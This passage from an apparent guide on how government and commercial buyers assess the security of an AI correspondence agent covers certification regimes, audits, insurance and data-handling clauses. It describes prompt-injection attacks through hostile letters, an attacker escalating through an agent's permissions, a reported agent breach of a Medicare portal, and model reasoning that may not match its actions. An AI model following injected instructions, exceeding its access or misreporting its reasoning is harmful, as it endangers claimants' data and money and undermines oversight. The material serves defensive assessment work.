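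The eight safeguards stay the same, but the model calls go through the department's gateway. The assessor can reuse the 150 hostile letters, and the office can run some of them every night as part of continuous monitoring. The schedule grows from the civilian agency's 16 weeks to 22, assuming the vendor already has its provisional authorization and the gateway connection and monitoring add six weeks. The office should confirm that the department still accepts the vendor, given the department's dispute with Anthropic.

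Letters from service members may contain classified information, a problem the civilian agency would rarely face. A soldier asking about a housing payment might mention when and where his unit will deploy. If that detail is classified, his letter causes a data spill as soon as the agent reads it. The office should encrypt each letter under a separate key so that staff can destroy one without losing the others. They also need to find any copies in the agent's memory, its logs and the vendor's systems.

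If the office hires a company to run the agent, the agent still needs an ATO. For now, a company that only scans paper letters on its own computers can usually assess itself under SP 800-171.

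## What other governments require

A benefits agency in London or Canberra faces the same hostile letters as one in Washington, but it requires different proof before it lets an AI agent answer them. Most of what other governments have published about AI agents is non-binding advice. The rules that bind agencies are usually older and cover cloud services, personal data and purchasing in general.

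### Joint guidance from five countries

The closest thing to a shared position is the May 2026 guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five allied agencies. The agencies tell operators to begin with a narrow set of actions, add more as test results come in, and remove some after a failure. The operator or designer, not the agent, decides which actions need a person's approval. An agent that is unsure should stop and hand the case to a person, and requests to delete logs should wait for a person's review.

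The agencies also want software to check an agent's permissions at every call. In one of their examples, a customer support agent receives broad access at startup and keeps relying on it. An attacker compromises a scheduling component, uses the agent to reach account-management functions, and moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. A check at each call could have stopped the attacker from reaching the account-management functions.

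They also suggest considering whether the job needs an agent. If many of the 10,000 daily letters are only questions about when the next payment will arrive, printing the date on every statement might remove more work than an agent could, with less risk.

None of this is binding. The agencies phrase it as recommendations, and a disclaimer warns readers not to rely on it in any particular situation. The British co-author, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), says in its *Cyber Security of AI Code of Practice and Technical Standard* that it is neither a policy department nor a regulator.

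The agencies concede that gaps in current evaluation methods make it nearly impossible to validate an agent's security reliably. That supports their preference for narrow permissions and reversible actions, but it leaves an approver without a test that would show whether an agent is secure.

### The United Kingdom

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) is voluntary. The government justified a separate code for AI by citing risks that ordinary software doesn't have, including data poisoning and indirect prompt injection. The code's 13 principles include evaluating threats and enabling human responsibility for systems (Business Wales, *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*). They cover five phases, ending with "secure end of life" (Regulation Tomorrow, *Government publishes new AI cyber security code of practice and implementation guide*, 2025).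 For the correspondence agent, that phase would mean revoking its credentials and deleting the claimants' details from its memory, which a team busy with a replacement can easily forget.

The UK government's *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* set out a plan to submit the text to ETSI, a European standards body, and then update the code to match the resulting international standard. ETSI released the standard, EN 304 223, in December 2025, and techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* (2026) said the matching update to the code would come soon. The standard is now a European Norm, according to the AI Standards Hub, but it stays voluntary unless a law or contract refers to it. British and French departments could both require it in contracts, which makes it more useful to a vendor than a national code. It sets a baseline for AI systems in general, so a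 department would still have to specify its own payment limits and approval queue.

Britain's Secure by Design policy requires central government departments to manage cyber risk throughout a digital project. Suppliers that handle certain personal data usually need Cyber Essentials, a certificate for basic protections such as firewalls and software updates. Central departments must also publish a record of algorithmic tools that significantly influence decisions about the public.

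Britain has no equivalent of FedRAMP certification. A vendor can list its product on G-Cloud, the government's catalogue of cloud services, but the vendor supplies most of the security details itself. The department buying the product has to gather the evidence and decide whether to accept the risk.

British policy does not generally require departments to keep OFFICIAL information, the lowest classification, inside the country. A department that sends it abroad must still comply with data protection law and assess the risk. The Procurement Act 2023 lets departments exclude a supplier on national security grounds, and ministers can bar a supplier from public contracts more widely.

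### Australia

Australia's process is closer to the American one. The Protective Security Policy Framework (PSPF) sets binding requirements for departments and other bodies that are legally part of the national government. The current version is dated 1 July 2026, according to the Department of Home Affairs' *PSPF Annual Release* (2026). The controls are in the Information Security Manual (ISM), a catalogue comparable to SP 800-53. The manual is neither legislation nor a certificate, as the security consultancy Cybernion points out in *What Is the ISM?* (2026).

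The InfoSec Registered Assessors Program (IRAP) links the PSPF and the ISM. The PSPF requires an assessor endorsed by the Australian Signals Directorate to examine cloud and outsourced systems that hold information up to SECRET. The directorate's *IRAP policy and procedures* (2020) requires assessors to be Australian citizens with a security clearance. They work independently of the directorate and judge how effective the relevant ISM controls are. An authorising officer then uses their report to decide whether the system may operate.

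An IRAP assessment has no pass mark, so a vendor's claim that its service is "IRAP assessed" means only that an assessor has examined it. The report may list many weaknesses, so the officer has to read it.

The report may also be out of date. A cloud provider needs an assessment from the previous 24 months, made against the ISM edition current at the time, according to Cybernion's *Do we need an IRAP assessment?*. In December 2026, an assessment from early 2025 would still count, despite predating this year's changes on AI. Vikash notes in *ISM June 2026 changes* that the directorate publishes a list of added, amended and removed controls with each edition. The officer can therefore ask the vendor about those changes without repeating the whole assessment.

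One of those changes, to control ISM-2113, matters a good deal for agents. The control used to recommend that AI applications flag risky actions, as each organisation defined them, for human approval. The Australian Signals Directorate's *ISM September 2026 changes* (2026) replaced this with a recommendation to require human approval before any sensitive or high-impact action. An agency could previously have defined "risky" as only payments to recently changed addresses. Such a narrow definition would now be hard to defend, although the agency still has to decide what counts as high-impact. The control remains a recommendation, but an assessor can report that it is missing, and the authorising officer would then have to explain why the agent runs without it.

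The Australian Signals Directorate's *Cyber security principles* (2026) makes the board or executive committee accountable for keeping AI secure, controllable and under human supervision. Separate guidance for government use of agents recommends central oversight points called "control towers" and secure disposal of an agent's memory, tools and logs, according to Digital Watch's *Australia issues guidance for government use of agentic AI*.

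A separate scheme, the Hosting Certification Framework, covers location and ownership. Sensitive government data, whole-of-government systems and systems classified PROTECTED must be hosted by a certified provider, according to Cybernion's *IRAP and the Hosting Certification Framework*. A vendor can have a current IRAP assessment and still fail this requirement. The details may change because the latest PSPF allows for future reforms to the scheme (Department of Home Affairs, *PSPF Release 2026 now available*, 2026).

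Australia is likely to pass more laws on AI. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government announced plans in November for an AI safety regulator and mandatory security protections, after an OpenAI agent breached a Medicare data portal. AI companies would face the penalties. The government also accepted 18 recommendations from a review of AI-related cyber risks, but these did not themselves create a duty to report incidents, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026).

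A September order more immediately affects anyone connecting an agent to an old database. It gives departments six months to take stock of their outdated systems, according to iTnews' *Home Affairs orders gov-wide 'legacy' system stocktake within six months*. Those systems may well include a claimant database.

### The European Union and data sovereignty

European public buyers often ask who could force a vendor to hand over data or switch off a service. US law can compel an American company to produce data it controls even if the data is stored in Frankfurt, so the location of the servers alone does not settle the question. Data residency rules require storage in a particular place, while data sovereignty rules also cover who owns the provider and which country's law governs it.

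The EU has no single answer. Its governments argued for years over whether a planned EU-wide cloud certificate should include sovereignty conditions, and national schemes developed in the meantime:

- France's SecNumCloud requires the provider to have its head office in the EU and limits outside ownership to 24% for any one non-EU shareholder and 39% for all of them together. French law requires state bodies to use commercial clouds with this kind of protection for particularly sensitive data.
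- Germany's C5 is a catalogue of cloud controls that an independent auditor checks, much as in a SOC 2 report. The provider has to disclose where it operates and which laws apply to it, but a foreign owner does not disqualify it.

A 2023 regulation requires EU institutions to manage cyber risk. In October 2025, the European Commission published a Cloud Sovereignty Framework for a cloud tender worth up to €180 million. It rates bidders on eight objectives, including legal control, supply chain and technology, and sets a minimum level for each. The framework bound only companies that bid for that tender, so other public buyers in Europe did not have to use it.

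An American model vendor cannot meet the French ownership limits by opening a data centre in Paris. It could license its technology to a European-controlled company, or the buyer could run an open-weight model (one whose files anyone can download) on a qualifying cloud. These arrangements reduce the risk that a foreign government will read the letters or cut off the service, but they don't protect against a letter that contains hostile instructions. The permitted model may resist injection less well than the one it replaces, so the agency should run the same attack tests on both before deciding. The AI Act and other EU laws that also bind private companies apply in addition to these purchasing rules.

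### Singapore

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority released its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026, before most governments had published guidance on agents. The framework recommends that organisations limit an agent's powers before launch, make people accountable for it, apply technical controls and prepare its users. It also recommends that they require human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions and watch for reviewers who trust the agent too readily.

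The framework is voluntary and is meant for organisations in general. Singapore's government agencies also follow internal technology rules, which determine whether an agency may run a particular system. A vendor can use the framework to organise its evidence but can't present following it as government approval.

### How the requirements compare

| Buyer | Proof | Data | Vendors |
|---|---|---|---|
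| US civilian agency | Binding: FedRAMP certification for the cloud service, then an ATO | Binding: federal information rules; GSA AI clause if it is in the contract | Binding: federal rules narrow the choice |
| British department | Binding: the department's own risk process. Advice: AI security code and EN 304 223 | Binding: data protection law; no general duty to keep OFFICIAL data in Britain | Binding: Cyber Essentials for some contracts; national security exclusions |
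| Australian agency | Binding: IRAP assessment of outsourced and cloud systems, then an officer's decision. Advice: individual ISM controls | Binding: rules for each classification | Binding: certified hosting for sensitive data |
| EU public buyer | Varies: SecNumCloud in France, C5 in Germany, tender conditions at the Commission | Binding: data protection law; sovereignty conditions in some purchases | Ownership limits in some purchases |
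| Singapore agency | Binding: internal government rules. Advice: framework for agentic AI | Binding: internal government rules | The agentic framework leaves the choice to the buyer |

Approval in one country helps in another mainly because the vendor can reuse the evidence, but it does not replace the local decision. A FedRAMP assessor's report cannot substitute for an IRAP assessment, which only assessors endorsed in Australia may carry out. FedRAMP, in turn, lists no foreign government's scheme among the outside assessments that count towards Class A.

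Even the largest vendors repeat the assessment process for other governments. Microsoft already sells to the US government, but it obtained new IRAP assessments of Azure, Dynamics 365 and Microsoft 365 for information up to PROTECTED (Microsoft, 2026). By contrast, buyers in many countries recognise a SOC 2 report or an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate.

### Offering the correspondence agent to Britain or Australia

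Suppose a company sells the correspondence agent as a finished service. The US benefits agency wrote its own scaffolding and tools, but a foreign buyer would get them from the company, which would also store the letters. The buyer would then have to assess the scaffolding, tools and storage as part of the outside service.

For a British agency, the eight safeguards could stay as they are. The company would probably need Cyber Essentials, and the agency would need to know where the model processes each letter, because many letters contain health information. An endpoint in London is not enough if the vendor sends requests overseas at busy times. The agency would publish a transparency record and give claimants a way to get human review of significant automated decisions. The attack tests would also need new letters, some in Welsh, because a model that resists a hostile instruction in English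 may follow it in another language.

An Australian agency would probably mark the letters OFFICIAL: Sensitive, one step above OFFICIAL. The company would then need a certified host and an IRAP assessment of the whole service, and the model vendor would have to offer its model on that host. If the vendor doesn't, the company would have to change models and repeat the attack tests.

The amended ISM control would also increase the clerks' work. Reviewing 200 address changes already takes ten hours a day. If the agent also releases 400 payments a day and the agency treats them all as high-impact, reviews would take 30 hours a day in total, or about four clerks. The agency could exempt small payments, but it would have to justify the threshold to its authorising officer.

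Some of the American work would carry over. If half of the 400 hours of security documentation and a quarter of the 600 hours of assessment didn't need repeating, the company and agency would save 350 of the original 1,670 hours, or about a fifth. These shares are assumptions, and the saving depends on whether the team kept its test letters, results and control notes in a form an assessor unfamiliar with FedRAMP can follow.

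## Proving an agent's security to a commercial customer

A company that buys an agent, or entrusts its data to a business that runs one, has to decide for itself whether the agent is safe enough, because no official signs an authorization to operate for a private company's agent. The seller provides and pays for most of the evidence.

### What a buyer asks for

A review usually starts with a security questionnaire, in which the seller answers up to several hundred questions about itself. Many questionnaires predate agents, so a seller can truthfully say that it restricts staff access to customer data while its agent holds a credential that opens every record. Customers learn more by asking which tools the agent can call, which of them change data or move money, and how long the agent took to stop in the last drill.

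The buyer may ask for a penetration test, in which a hired firm attacks the system for a week or two and lists the weaknesses it found. A clean result may only mean that the testers ran out of time. Many tests cover the website and the network but not the model, so the buyer should check the scope to confirm that the testers also tried to manipulate the model with hostile messages.

Contract promises cover some of the risk that the evidence doesn't rule out. The seller agrees to maintain certain controls, allow audits and pay for losses it causes. But sellers often cap their liability at one year's fees. If a customer pays $300,000 a year and a leak costs $5 million to clean up, that cap would leave the customer to pay $4.7 million.

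### Reports and certificates

Outside assessors produce most of the remaining evidence. These are the main kinds:

| Instrument | Who issues it | What it examines | Period | What it can miss in an agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type II | A licensed accounting firm | The company's controls over security and, if it chooses, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy | Usually the past 3 to 12 months | Whether the model follows hostile instructions |
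| ISO/IEC 27001 | A certification body | How the company manages information security | Three years, with yearly checks | How any particular agent behaves |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | A certification body | How the company manages its AI | Three years, with yearly checks | Whether a particular agent's safeguards work |
| Cloud Security Alliance's AI controls and registry | The company itself at the first level; outside assessors above that | The company's practices against a catalogue of AI controls | Reassessment at least yearly | Anything the company misjudges about itself, at the first level |
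| AIUC-1 | The company AIUC, after an outside audit | One agent system's controls and its response to attacks | One year, with quarterly tests | The customer's own settings and tools |

The American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the US accountants' professional body, sets the criteria for SOC 2. The audited company chooses its own controls, and the auditor judges whether they meet the criteria. The company also decides which system the report covers. A firm that sells an agent can leave its model vendor out and describe only how it monitors that vendor, which auditors call the "carve-out" method. A buyer who reads only the auditor's opinion could easily assume that the report covers the whole agent.

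The audit firm Sensiba argues in *AI Accuracy* that SOC reports focus on IT controls and don't independently validate an AI system's accuracy or oversight. Sensiba sells a supplement called an agreed-upon procedures report, in which an accountant carries out specific checks and reports the findings. The correspondence agent's owner could have an accountant run the 150 hostile letters through the agent and count the successful attacks. The accountant gives no overall opinion, so the report's reader would have to judge whether those were the right letters to test.

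The AICPA is updating SOC 2. Umesh (2026) reported in October, in *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*, that the draft adds "points of focus" on prompt manipulation, data poisoning, model monitoring and risks from automated decisions. Points of focus guide an auditor's judgment under a criterion. Under the current criteria, a company doesn't have to satisfy every one, so a report under the new version might still contain no prompt-injection test. Comments are open until 15 January 2027, and the new criteria would apply to engagements starting on or after 31 December 2027, though auditors could adopt them early.

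In November, the AICPA also proposed new criteria for how companies describe the audited system (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*). This could matter as much to buyers of agents, because they learn from the description whether the report covers the model and its tools.

The two ISO certificates cover management systems, meaning a company's policies, assigned responsibilities and reviews. Sensiba says that ISO/IEC 42001 works well for governing AI across an organisation but does not measure whether a particular agent's safeguards work. A company could hold both and still run a payments agent that nobody has attacked in a test. For ISO/IEC 27001, the buyer should ask for the statement of applicability, which lists the controls the company applies and explains why it left out any others.

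The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry nonprofit, publishes an AI Controls Matrix and a public registry of companies' assessments. In its guidelines for companies that use AI, the Alliance calls for assessors independent of the teams that build and run the system, and for adversarial testing "where applicable". In its guidelines for companies that build AI applications, it also calls for assessments at least yearly and after significant changes. The registry makes it easy to compare sellers, but its self-assessments are still questionnaires that sellers fill out themselves.

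### AIUC-1, a standard for agents

AIUC-1, a standard launched in 2025 by the startup Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), comes closest to examining the agent itself. AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, sent to an international financial body in July 2026, includes the standard's requirements. Requirement D003 requires safeguards against unauthorised tool calls, and D004 requires outside experts to test tool calls at least every three months. Other requirements cover leaks of personal data, invented answers and plans for failures.

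*What is AIUC-1?* (Sigman, 2026) describes a certification process that usually takes four to eight weeks. AIUC compares the company's practices with the standard, helps it close the gaps, and then runs attacks against the agent. An accredited auditor reviews the evidence, and AIUC issues the certificate. Schellman, which employs Sigman and was the first accredited auditor, says there are thousands of attacks, all based on real incidents. BSI offers an audit of the company's operational controls under the same scheme (*AIUC Agentic AI Certification*).

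AIUC's response gives an example that closely fits the correspondence agent's payment tool, in which the risk is that an agent attempts an unauthorised refund or calls the wrong payment tool. The auditor would look at the tool's authorisation settings, transaction limits and call records. A separate test would try to make the agent take unauthorised actions and read restricted data. SOC 2 requires only the evidence from settings, limits and records, and only if the company lists those controls.

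The main objection to AIUC-1 is that AIUC lacks independence. The security executive Lenny Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes available. He compares this to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them. AIUC also accredits the auditors, and each seller picks its own auditor. According to Sigman's account, AIUC also helps fix an agent's weaknesses before testing it, so it partly tests its own advice.

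AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money if certified agents caused losses. This gives them an incentive to certify strictly, but its strength depends on how much of each loss AIUC bears. *AIUC-1*, a podcast with co-founder Rajiv Dattani, mentions insurance through Lloyd's of London. If insurers there carry most of the risk, AIUC has less reason to be strict.

In October 2026, the AICPA and AIUC launched a joint certification that they call the first comprehensive independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents, according to Bramwell's *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (2026). It combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1, according to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026). The AICPA's backing makes AIUC-1 less dependent on one startup's authority, but it does not address the insurance.

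An AIUC-1 certificate is still better evidence about an agent than either ISO certificate, if it covers the right agent. Zeltser notes that the standard doesn't define "AI agent", which leaves the seller to decide what to certify. He advises buyers to find out which tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered, and to ask for the latest quarterly results. Even AIUC, which sells certificates, told the financial body that a provider's certificate doesn't show that a customer has configured and controlled a particular deployment properly.

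### How an auditor would test one control

In this hypothetical example, the insurer wants its SOC 2 report to cover the correspondence agent. One of the insurer's controls lets the agent's account change an address only after a clerk approves the change. The auditor tests this control under criterion CC6.1, which covers access to systems and data.

1. The auditor reads the database rule that enforces approval. She then watches an engineer try to change an address with the agent's credential and no approval, and the database refuses.
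2. She gets a list of every address change over six months. It has to come from the database, because a list from the approval queue would omit any change that bypassed the queue. At 200 changes a day for 125 working days, the list has 25,000 entries.
3. She picks 40 entries at random. For each, she asks for the letter, the proposed change, the clerk's name, and the times of the approval and the change.
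4. In one case, the approval came an hour after the change, because an engineer had switched off the rule during an outage. She finds out how long it was off and how many other changes went through.
5. Under CC8.1, the criterion on system changes, she checks who can alter the rule and whether anyone reviewed what the engineer did.
6. She describes the test and the exception in the report, with the insurer's response, and decides whether the problem is serious enough to qualify her opinion.

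She was lucky to find the exception. If 1% of the changes, or 250 of them, had skipped approval, a random sample of 40 would include at least one of them only about a third of the time. Since both the approvals and the changes are in databases, matching all 25,000 by computer would be better. A customer can ask the insurer to do this even if the auditor doesn't.

The auditor also shouldn't accept the model's explanation of why it proposed a change. AIUC warns that a model's displayed reasoning may not match the steps it took, and recommends relying on records of its actions instead.

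Even a perfect audit result would show only that a clerk approved each change, not that the clerk read the request or that the agent resists hostile letters. But the insurer chooses its own controls, so it can add a monthly check with planted false requests, and the auditor then has to test that check too.

Software companies sell tools to produce this kind of evidence. Roval AI, for example, says its agent registry "satisfies" CC6.1 and its checks for unexpected changes satisfy CC8.1. The records could save an auditor a lot of time, but the auditor still decides whether the company being audited meets a criterion.

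### How far to trust an attestation report

The accounting profession has found problems in its own SOC 2 work. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* describes a risk that firms produce identical reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and tests because they don't adapt their audits to each client. The concern is greatest with firms that complete many audits using outside compliance platforms. The AICPA's Carl Mayes said that some firms were "leaning too heavily" on these platforms without using professional judgment.

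Identical tests are a particular problem for agents. A standard access-rights test checks whether former employees have lost their logins, but it won't reveal that an agent's token gives access to the whole claimant database.

The AICPA responded by tightening peer review, in which accountants examine one another's work. In a May 2026 alert, it told reviewers that a single SOC 2 file is often not enough to reveal the problem. If the risk looks high, reviewers may compare about five audits by different partners at the firm under review. From June, AICPA staff planned to contact review teams early. In a separate programme, experts check some of the reviewers' conclusions. A firm that fails may have to change its quality management or let outsiders review its finished audits.

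These measures should catch firms that copy reports wholesale, but they work slowly, and a customer may rely on a bad report for a year or more before anyone examines it. The AICPA article shows that some audits fell short but doesn't say how many. A buyer can check the report itself for signs that the auditor didn't look closely at the agent, such as tests that would fit any software company or a description that never mentions the agent's tools.

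### Insurance

Insurance pays for some losses, but a policy is only indirect evidence of security, because the insurer may have asked hard questions before issuing it or may simply have charged more. In February 2026, the voice-AI company ElevenLabs became the first to hold a policy backed by AIUC-1 certification, according to AgentInsured's *AIUC-1 and the ElevenLabs milestone*.

Ordinary insurance policies may not cover an agent's mistakes. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional generative AI exclusions for general liability policies. Insurers can also dispute a crime policy claim for a payment that an authorised system made voluntarily. A buyer should therefore read the exclusions instead of accepting a one-page certificate of insurance.

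The size of the policy should match what the agent can do. AIUC suggests measuring the value and speed of the transactions an agent can make, and how long its owner needs to detect and reverse errors. If the correspondence agent can release 400 payments of $500 a day, a fault that lasts five working days could cost $1 million, not counting any claims over leaked records.

### Sectors with their own rules

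In health care, the main US law is HIPAA, which covers health insurers, most health-care providers, and companies that handle patient data for them. Its security rule requires them to assess risks to electronic health information, limit access to it, and keep records of activity. A model vendor that processes this information for an insurer must sign a contract accepting HIPAA duties. The health department doesn't recognise any private certificate as proof of compliance, so an insurer can use a SOC 2 report only as supporting evidence. In January 2025, the department proposed stricter security rules, and a team should check whether they have taken effect.

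Many states have adopted a 2023 model bulletin from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners that calls for insurers to keep a written programme for their use of AI, including AI from outside suppliers. State insurance examiners can ask to see the programme.

US bank supervisors hold a bank responsible for what its suppliers do. In joint guidance from 2023, the Federal Reserve and two other regulators ask banks to check suppliers before signing and to monitor them afterwards, with more scrutiny for critical activities. The guidance isn't specific to agents. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body whose members include the Federal Reserve and the US Treasury, addressed agents more directly in June 2026. TechInformed (2026) reported that the FSB proposed 12 practices, with stronger controls on agents, and planned a final version for October.

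FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) proposes non-binding practices and says they are not meant as an international standard. According to AIUC's response, the proposals for agents include minimal access, transaction controls, kill switches and monitoring of individual actions. The FSB also asks firms to assess whether an agent's actions were appropriate, not only whether it reached its goal.

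The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) binds banks, insurers and other financial firms. Since January 2025, these firms have had to keep a register of their technology suppliers and include specific terms in their contracts, including audit and exit rights for critical functions. Some larger firms must also commission realistic attack tests at least every three years. A firm can't keep relying on certificates alone for critical functions, so a vendor that offers only a SOC 2 report and refuses audits may lose the sale.

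PCI DSS, a private standard that card companies enforce through contracts, applies to every system that stores, processes or transmits payment card numbers. If a health plan member writes a card number in a letter to pay a premium, the standard could cover the agent's model, logs and memory. The simplest solution is to have ordinary code remove card numbers before the letter reaches the model, but the code may miss a handwritten one.

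The EU AI Act applies to some companies outside the EU if people in the EU use their systems' output. For "high-risk" uses, it imposes extra duties such as logging, human oversight and cybersecurity. A July 2026 amendment postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. Developers of systems for most listed uses check their own compliance, so customers will still want outside evidence.

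The list includes AI that decides who receives public benefits and AI that assesses risk or sets prices for health insurance. A European health insurer's correspondence agent would probably fall outside it, since it only answers letters and makes small payments. The same agent could be high-risk at a European benefits agency if it decides who gets a payment.

### Whether commercial requirements are lighter

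The legal minimum for security is lower for commercial agents than for federal ones. A federal agency must do some testing before it launches an agent, while a company with no sector regulator and undemanding customers can launch one without any. The difference is much smaller for a health insurer with large customers.

| | Federal agency | Private company |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 16 weeks in the example, if the vendor already has certification | From a few days to most of a year for a first SOC 2 Type II report |
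| Cost | About $200,000 in the example | From almost nothing to a similar amount |
| Independence | The cloud vendor usually chooses and pays its assessor, but an agency official reviews the results | The seller chooses and pays its auditor, and each customer reviews the results |
| Public visibility | FedRAMP lists certified services; detailed evidence has limited circulation | SOC 2 reports are confidential; the AI registry is public |
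| If the agent fails | The official can withdraw the authorization | Customers can leave or sue, and regulators can impose penalties |

The insurer's costs for the first year might look like this, at the same assumed rate of $120 an hour:

| Work | Hours |
|---|---|
| Review the model vendor's evidence | 60 |
| Assess risks under HIPAA | 100 |
| Write the security documents | 150 |
| Outside attack tests | 300 |
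| Fix weaknesses and retest | 300 |
| Executive review | 40 |
| Add the agent to the SOC 2 report | 300 |
| Answer questionnaires from 40 customers | 240 |
| Total | 1,490 |

The insurer's total is about $179,000, roughly 90% of the agency's cost. The insurer can launch after the first six items, which cost $114,000 and might take ten weeks. The agency has to prove its case to one official, whereas the insurer has to answer questionnaires from 40 customers every year. An insurer with ten customers would save 180 hours, so the comparison depends on the number of customers.

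The commercial route is weaker when something goes wrong. An authorizing official can order the agency's agent shut down the same day. The insurer's customers may not hear about a problem for weeks, and most of them can only threaten to leave at the next renewal.

### The evidence for the insurer's agent

As the model vendor's customer, the insurer first needs the vendor's SOC 2 Type II report, with a description that covers the endpoint the agent uses, and a signed HIPAA contract. It should also ask how the model performed against attackers who could adapt to its defences. If the vendor has no such results, the insurer has to focus more of its own testing on the payment and address tools.

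The insurer's own customers are the employers that buy its health plans. A large employer with a competent security team would ask for:

- a short description of the agent, including its model version, tools, credentials and payment limits
- a SOC 2 Type II report that covers the agent, and an explanation of anything it leaves out
- separate attack success rates for false address changes, false payments and leaked records
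- results from tests that assumed the model was already hijacked
- a summary of the HIPAA risk assessment and confirmation that the model vendor has signed its contract
- the time the agent took to stop in the last drill, and the number of records staff restored
- a complete log entry for one invented letter
- the insurance policy's exclusions
- the name of the executive who accepted the remaining risk, and any conditions on the launch

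An AIUC-1 certificate could replace some of the attack tests if it covered this agent with these tools, but it would be nearly irrelevant if the insurer had certified only a chatbot on its website.

The insurer may resist handing over detailed attack results, since they would help an attacker. It can instead show them to the employer's security staff on a call, or let an outside firm confirm them. An employer with 40 workers is unlikely to be offered either option, and will probably have to rely on the SOC 2 report alone.

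## Handling government data and customer data

An agent copies personal information into more places than a clerk would, because its scaffolding sends each letter to a model and usually logs the same text. The benefits agency and the insurer can secure these copies in much the same way, but they follow different rules on who owns the copies, how long someone must keep them, and what the model vendor may do with the ones it holds.

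### Where one letter leaves data

Suppose a claimant writes to the benefits agency to say that she has moved and that her last payment never arrived. By the time she gets a reply, her details may be in eleven places:

| Place | What it holds | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Incoming mail system | The scanned letter or email, with attachments | The agency |
| Scaffolding's queue and temporary files | The letter's text and the form that the first model filled in | The agency |
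| Model service | Prompts and answers, for as long as the vendor keeps them | The vendor |
| Claimant database | Her new address, and the old one in case someone has to restore it | The agency |
| Approval queue | The letter, her record, the proposed change and the clerk's name | The agency |
| Payment system | The amount, date and bank account | The finance office |
| Outgoing mail system | The reply | The agency |
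| Agent's memory | A note that she is waiting for a missing payment | The agency, or the vendor if it supplies the memory feature |
| Action log | The text each model received, its output, and each tool call and result | The agency |
| Error-tracking tools | Extracts from calls that failed | Often an outside company |
| Backups and test files | Copies of any of the above | Whoever made them |

The model vendor receives more than the letter, because the scaffolding resends the whole block of text for each action. In the two-model design described earlier, the vendor receives the letter once but may receive the claimant's record several times. If the vendor keeps prompts for 30 days, it holds about 300,000 of the agency's letters at any time.

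An agent's memory is easy to overlook, but it can become a second claimant database without anyone planning it. If the agent saves one note per letter, it will have 3.65 million notes after a year, many of them about people's health or money. If all letters share a single memory, the agent can also put one claimant's details into another's reply. It is safer to attach each note to the claimant's record, where the record-by-record token protects it, and to give it an expiry date. Some agents also keep a search index that stores letters as lists of numbers. Someone who obtains the index may be able to reconstruct much of the text, so it needs the same protection as the letters.

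A developer who finds a letter that confuses the agent will want to save it for the next round of tests, and the copy then stays on a laptop long after the agency has closed the case. Rewriting the letter with invented details avoids keeping the real ones.

### How the GSA AI clause took shape

The GSA AI clause governs what an agency's model vendor may do with its copies of the agency's data. GSA wrote the clause to follow M-25-22, an OMB memo on buying AI, according to Wiley's alert *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions*.

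The clause went through three public versions in seven months. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) dates the first draft to 6 March 2026. After criticism from industry, GSA extended the comment period to 3 April and delayed the clause. GSA published a second draft on 17 June in *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026) and accepted comments until 3 August. It received more than 75 comments and issued the current version on 28 September.

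That version is a "class deviation", a departure from GSA's own acquisition regulation. It serves as policy until GSA withdraws it or completes a formal rulemaking. The rulemaking will include another comment period, so the terms may change again.

Much of the published commentary describes the drafts, so a team can easily quote a term that GSA has since changed. The table below separates the versions. "No reported change" means that Will mentions no change in an account of the September revisions, so the team should confirm the term in its own contract.

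| Term | March draft | June draft | September clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government data | Inputs and outputs, including logs | The same | Outputs exclude more of the vendor's own material |
| Government usage context | Mentioned but not defined | Mentioned but not defined | Defined |
| Training on government data | Banned | Banned | No reported change |
| Separation from other customers' data | Required | Required | No reported change |
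| Access by vendor staff | "Eyes off", with narrow exceptions | Detailed limits | Hosting, support, security and similar providers may have access where necessary |
| Deletion at the end of the contract | Required, with a written certificate | Required, with a written certificate | No reported change |
| Subcontractors | The contractor answers for its service providers | Terms depend on the company's role | Terms apply to subcontractors that handle government data |

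### Government data and usage context

The March draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), defines inputs as everything the government submits to the system, including prompts, standing instructions, source documents and knowledge bases. Outputs include the system's answers and actions, logs, metadata and anonymised data. For the correspondence agent, these definitions would cover the letter, the staff's instructions, the claimant's record, the draft reply and the tool calls. The vendor would not be allowed to use this data simply because it had removed the claimant's name.

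All three versions exclude some technical information from outputs because a vendor needs it to run the service. The drafts gave token counts and processing times as examples, but only if they revealed nothing about how the government used the system. GSA had not defined that condition. Tillipman (2026) pointed out in *The Most Important Phrase in GSA’s Revised AI Clause Has No Definition* that the same kind of record could therefore be either an output or excluded.

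The condition matters because a promise not to train on a customer's data covers only one use of it. A vendor could keep that promise and still study when the benefits agency sends the most text, which tasks its staff abandon and how often the model refuses a request. It might learn the agency's needs from these patterns and raise its price at renewal. The September definition of government usage context also covers records that support a material inference about the government's nonpublic work.

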